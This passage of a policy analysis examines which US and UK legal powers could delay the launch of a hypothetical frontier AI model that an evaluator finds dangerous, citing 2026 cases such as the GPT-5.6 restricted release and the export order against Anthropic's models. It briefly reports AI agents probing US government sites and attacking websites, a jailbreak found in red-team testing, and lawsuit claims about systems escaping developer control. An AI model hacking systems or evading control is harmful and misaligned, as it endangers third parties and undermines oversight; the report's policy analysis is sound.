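A developer could still decide to delay its own model. In late September 2026, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns, according to WDBO's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). A company that waits alone mainly risks losing sales to rivals. Companies that agree to wait together may also face legal trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a lawsuit that accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

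### Who would know?

The developer would probably be the first to learn that a model was dangerous, since evaluators normally report to the developer. Who else found out would depend on who ran the test. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff could warn the Commerce Secretary that day. AISI could warn ministers and the NCSC. A private evaluator might have promised the developer to keep its findings confidential.

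The company would not have to tell any government before launch day. California's SB 53 requires a report with each new model and quick notice of serious incidents, but a worrying test result is not in itself an incident. New York's RAISE Act does not apply until January.

American officials might already have access to the model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design a voluntary early-access scheme. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that, under the scheme, developers may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Officials could ask for more tests in that time, but neither CAISI nor AISI could require them.

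The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the FTC sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October for records of safety incidents. Such a demand could reveal an evaluator's report, but probably not within a week, and it would not require the company to run another test.

The warning could also come from outside any official scheme. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, AISI and private testers tried to bypass its safeguards. But the finding that led the US government to act came from researchers at Amazon after the model went on sale, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

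### A request to OpenAI

The closest real case is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the model's initial release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

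OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI proposed the companies, and officials gave feedback on them. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The general launch followed on 9 July.

*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had cleared the launch: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI could legally have refused to co-operate, but the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, and OpenAI knew it might face the same treatment. Fear was probably not its only reason for co-operating, since it had been discussing the launch with officials before Anthropic's withdrawal.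 It also thought co-operating was the best way to reach a wider launch within weeks.

The hypothetical model is more dangerous than GPT-5.6 appeared to be. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, GPT-5.6 found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. If officials heard about the hypothetical finding in time, they would very likely ask for a similar delay.

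However, they might not treat every company alike. Roytburg and Nolan quote critics who call the arrangement a "backdoor licensing regime", with no published criteria and no appeal. A well-connected company might get a polite request where a less popular one got an order.

### An order to Anthropic

On 12 June, two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic covered access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national anywhere, including the company's own staff.

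The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic argued that the government had found only a narrow jailbreak, and that the method exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. An administration official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

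The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and Johnson reported in CyberScoop that the models returned with new guardrails and classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. So the government got a model's safeguards changed without a statute on AI safety.

The order's legality is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But a person who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

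The government's best reply is that a rival could copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the essay, this is unconvincing because the rules already exempt a similar risk. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet showing a foreigner the finished program does not count as this kind of export. One customer sued over the order on 23 June, but the department lifted it a week later, which left the court little time to settle the question.

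The administration had also given up a clearer route when it dropped the Diffusion rule and its controls on model weights.

The June executive order would not necessarily prevent another such letter. Axios reports that the order bars mandatory licensing, but the sentence quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* is narrower. It begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a licensing requirement. Agencies therefore cannot use the order as a legal basis for licensing, but they keep the powers they already had. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

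In the hypothetical case, an export-control letter is therefore the strongest tool available. It could arrive within hours, and wilfully breaking export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Few companies would launch first and argue in court later. But the letter would restrict only foreigners' access, so a company that could check its customers' nationality might still launch to Americans, some of whom could be criminals. The letter could also prevent foreign engineers from helping to repair the safeguards.

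### Other American powers

Officials have used procurement against a developer, but not to stop a launch. In February 2026 the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its software without conditions. EY, a consultancy, thinks mandatory approval of new models would probably need an act of Congress, unless it were only a condition of selling to the government. Under such a condition, the cost of refusing would depend on how much federal business the company had.

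The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and the Treasury has used it to stop firms from providing some cloud services to Russia. Its use to block a frontier model is only theoretical, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, the act is a weaker basis than export law for restricting an American model. The act protects the exchange of "informational materials", which may include a model's output, and an existing emergency order on technology covers imports.

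The FTC can ask a court to stop a company that is about to break consumer protection law. Its case would be strongest if the company planned to advertise the model as safe while hiding the evaluator's finding. If the company disclosed the danger, the FTC would have to argue that the launch was unfair. It would need to show that the launch was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits did not outweigh it.

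State frontier laws would not stop the launch either. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. California could fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the $1 million maximum is small for a company of that size.

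State attorneys general can still try to stop a release under general law. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. On 28 September he asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan reports in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November, by which time the model in the hypothetical case would have been on sale for weeks.

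OpenAI had already paused training when Florida made its request, so the request did not cause the pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the pause two days before the request and linked it to incidents involving federal websites.

### What would a court need to find?

Private groups can also ask a court to stop a model. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the non-profits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

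The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A court can apply the law to a company that "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so it could act before a launch. The groups must show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that staff time an organisation spends responding to a business practice can count as such a loss.

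They must also show that the conduct is unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

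The claim about hacking looks strongest because hacking is already a crime. But the main federal and Californian laws punish people who act intentionally or knowingly, and the companies could argue that they never meant their agents to attack anyone. An evaluator's written warning would weaken that argument. The groups would still have to show that the model was likely to attack someone, since a test of ability shows only that it is capable of an attack.

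The complaint also includes a claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance. To uphold it, a judge would have to find that they cause, or will probably cause, substantial and unreasonable harm to the community. To decide whether the harm is unreasonable, the judge would have to weigh it against the benefits, and the same hacking skill also helps defenders find weaknesses.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Such statements show that executives take the danger seriously, but they are weak evidence of what a particular model will do in the near term. The complaint's examples of AI agents attacking real websites are more useful evidence,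 if the plaintiffs can prove them.

To stop a launch within a week, the groups would need a temporary order. A California judge would weigh their chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A request to hold back one model until its developer fixed a known weakness would have a better chance than one to freeze five companies' work. Courts in the state sometimes decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to decide complex economic policy, and they would be more likely to do so if asked for a general halt to frontier AI.

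The groups would also have to know about the test. In the hypothetical case, the evaluator has reported privately, so the people most willing to sue might not learn about it until after the launch.

### What could Britain do?

British ministers would start by asking the company to wait, but it could legally refuse. The NCSC could advise British businesses to avoid the model, and the company might lose some customers as a result. AISI could also alert CAISI, if AISI's agreement with the developer allowed it. Alerting CAISI may be Britain's best option with an American company, because the US government has shown that it can restrict access to a model within days.

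Existing regulators have enforcement powers, but these cover problems other than dangerous models. The Information Commissioner's Office can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully. In October 2023 it warned Snap that the company might have to withdraw its My AI chatbot from British users until it had properly assessed the privacy risks. Snap redid the assessment, and the regulator closed the case in 2024 without stopping the product. A model's ability to hack does not breach data protection law, so the regulator could not use this power to block its release on that ground.

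Prosecutors might also use the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it an offence to supply a program believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. An evaluator's warning could help to prove that the company believed this. But a prosecution would come after the release, and the company would reply that it had added safeguards to prevent such use.

Smith reads the clause ministers proposed in October as letting the government order some developers to test their models. She does not describe a power to halt a launch, so under the clause ministers might learn more about a model's dangers and still be unable to keep it off the market.

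A British order would also be hard to enforce against a firm based abroad. American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign governments, so Britain would have to rely on the company's British offices, bank accounts and customers. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. A frontier developer with a London office and many British customers has more to lose than 4chan. But it could comply by withholding the model only from Britain, and criminals elsewhere could still use it.

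A delay would also keep the model from defenders. Smith points out that in October 2026 someone used OpenAI's tools to find a weakness in PHP, a programming language that experts think 70% of websites use. A limited release like that of GPT-5.6 may be safer than a complete halt, because it lets selected defenders use the model before criminals can.

The table covers the hypothetical American model.

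| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Whom must the company tell before launch? | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who can insist on more tests? | Nobody | Nobody, though the proposed clause might change this |
| Who can delay the launch? | The Commerce Department, with an export order of doubtful legality, or a court | Nobody but the developer |
| What would refusal cost? | Possible prosecution for defying an export order; for refusing a request, the risk of receiving one | Goodwill and perhaps some customers |
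| What is the closest real case? | GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited for about two weeks | None known |

### If the model is Chinese and open-weight

Suppose a company in China publishes the weights of an equally capable model without warning. The Chinese government could have stopped the release, but the US and UK governments would not have tested the model and would learn of it at the same time as everyone else.

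American officials could forbid companies to use the model. The emergency order on technology imports fits this case better than that of an American model, which it suits poorly. The Commerce Department used the order in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. Officials could also press American websites to remove the files and restrict the developer's access to American chips. Britain could tell essential services not to use the model if the October clause became law. But criminals would ignore these rules, and anyone who had already downloaded the weights could copy them.

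CAISI and AISI could at least test Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. A developer that published a model's weights on the day it released the model would leave no time for such testing.

The possibility of such a release also weakens the case for holding back an American model for long. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that Chinese developers kept releasing strong open-weight models while Anthropic's were restricted.
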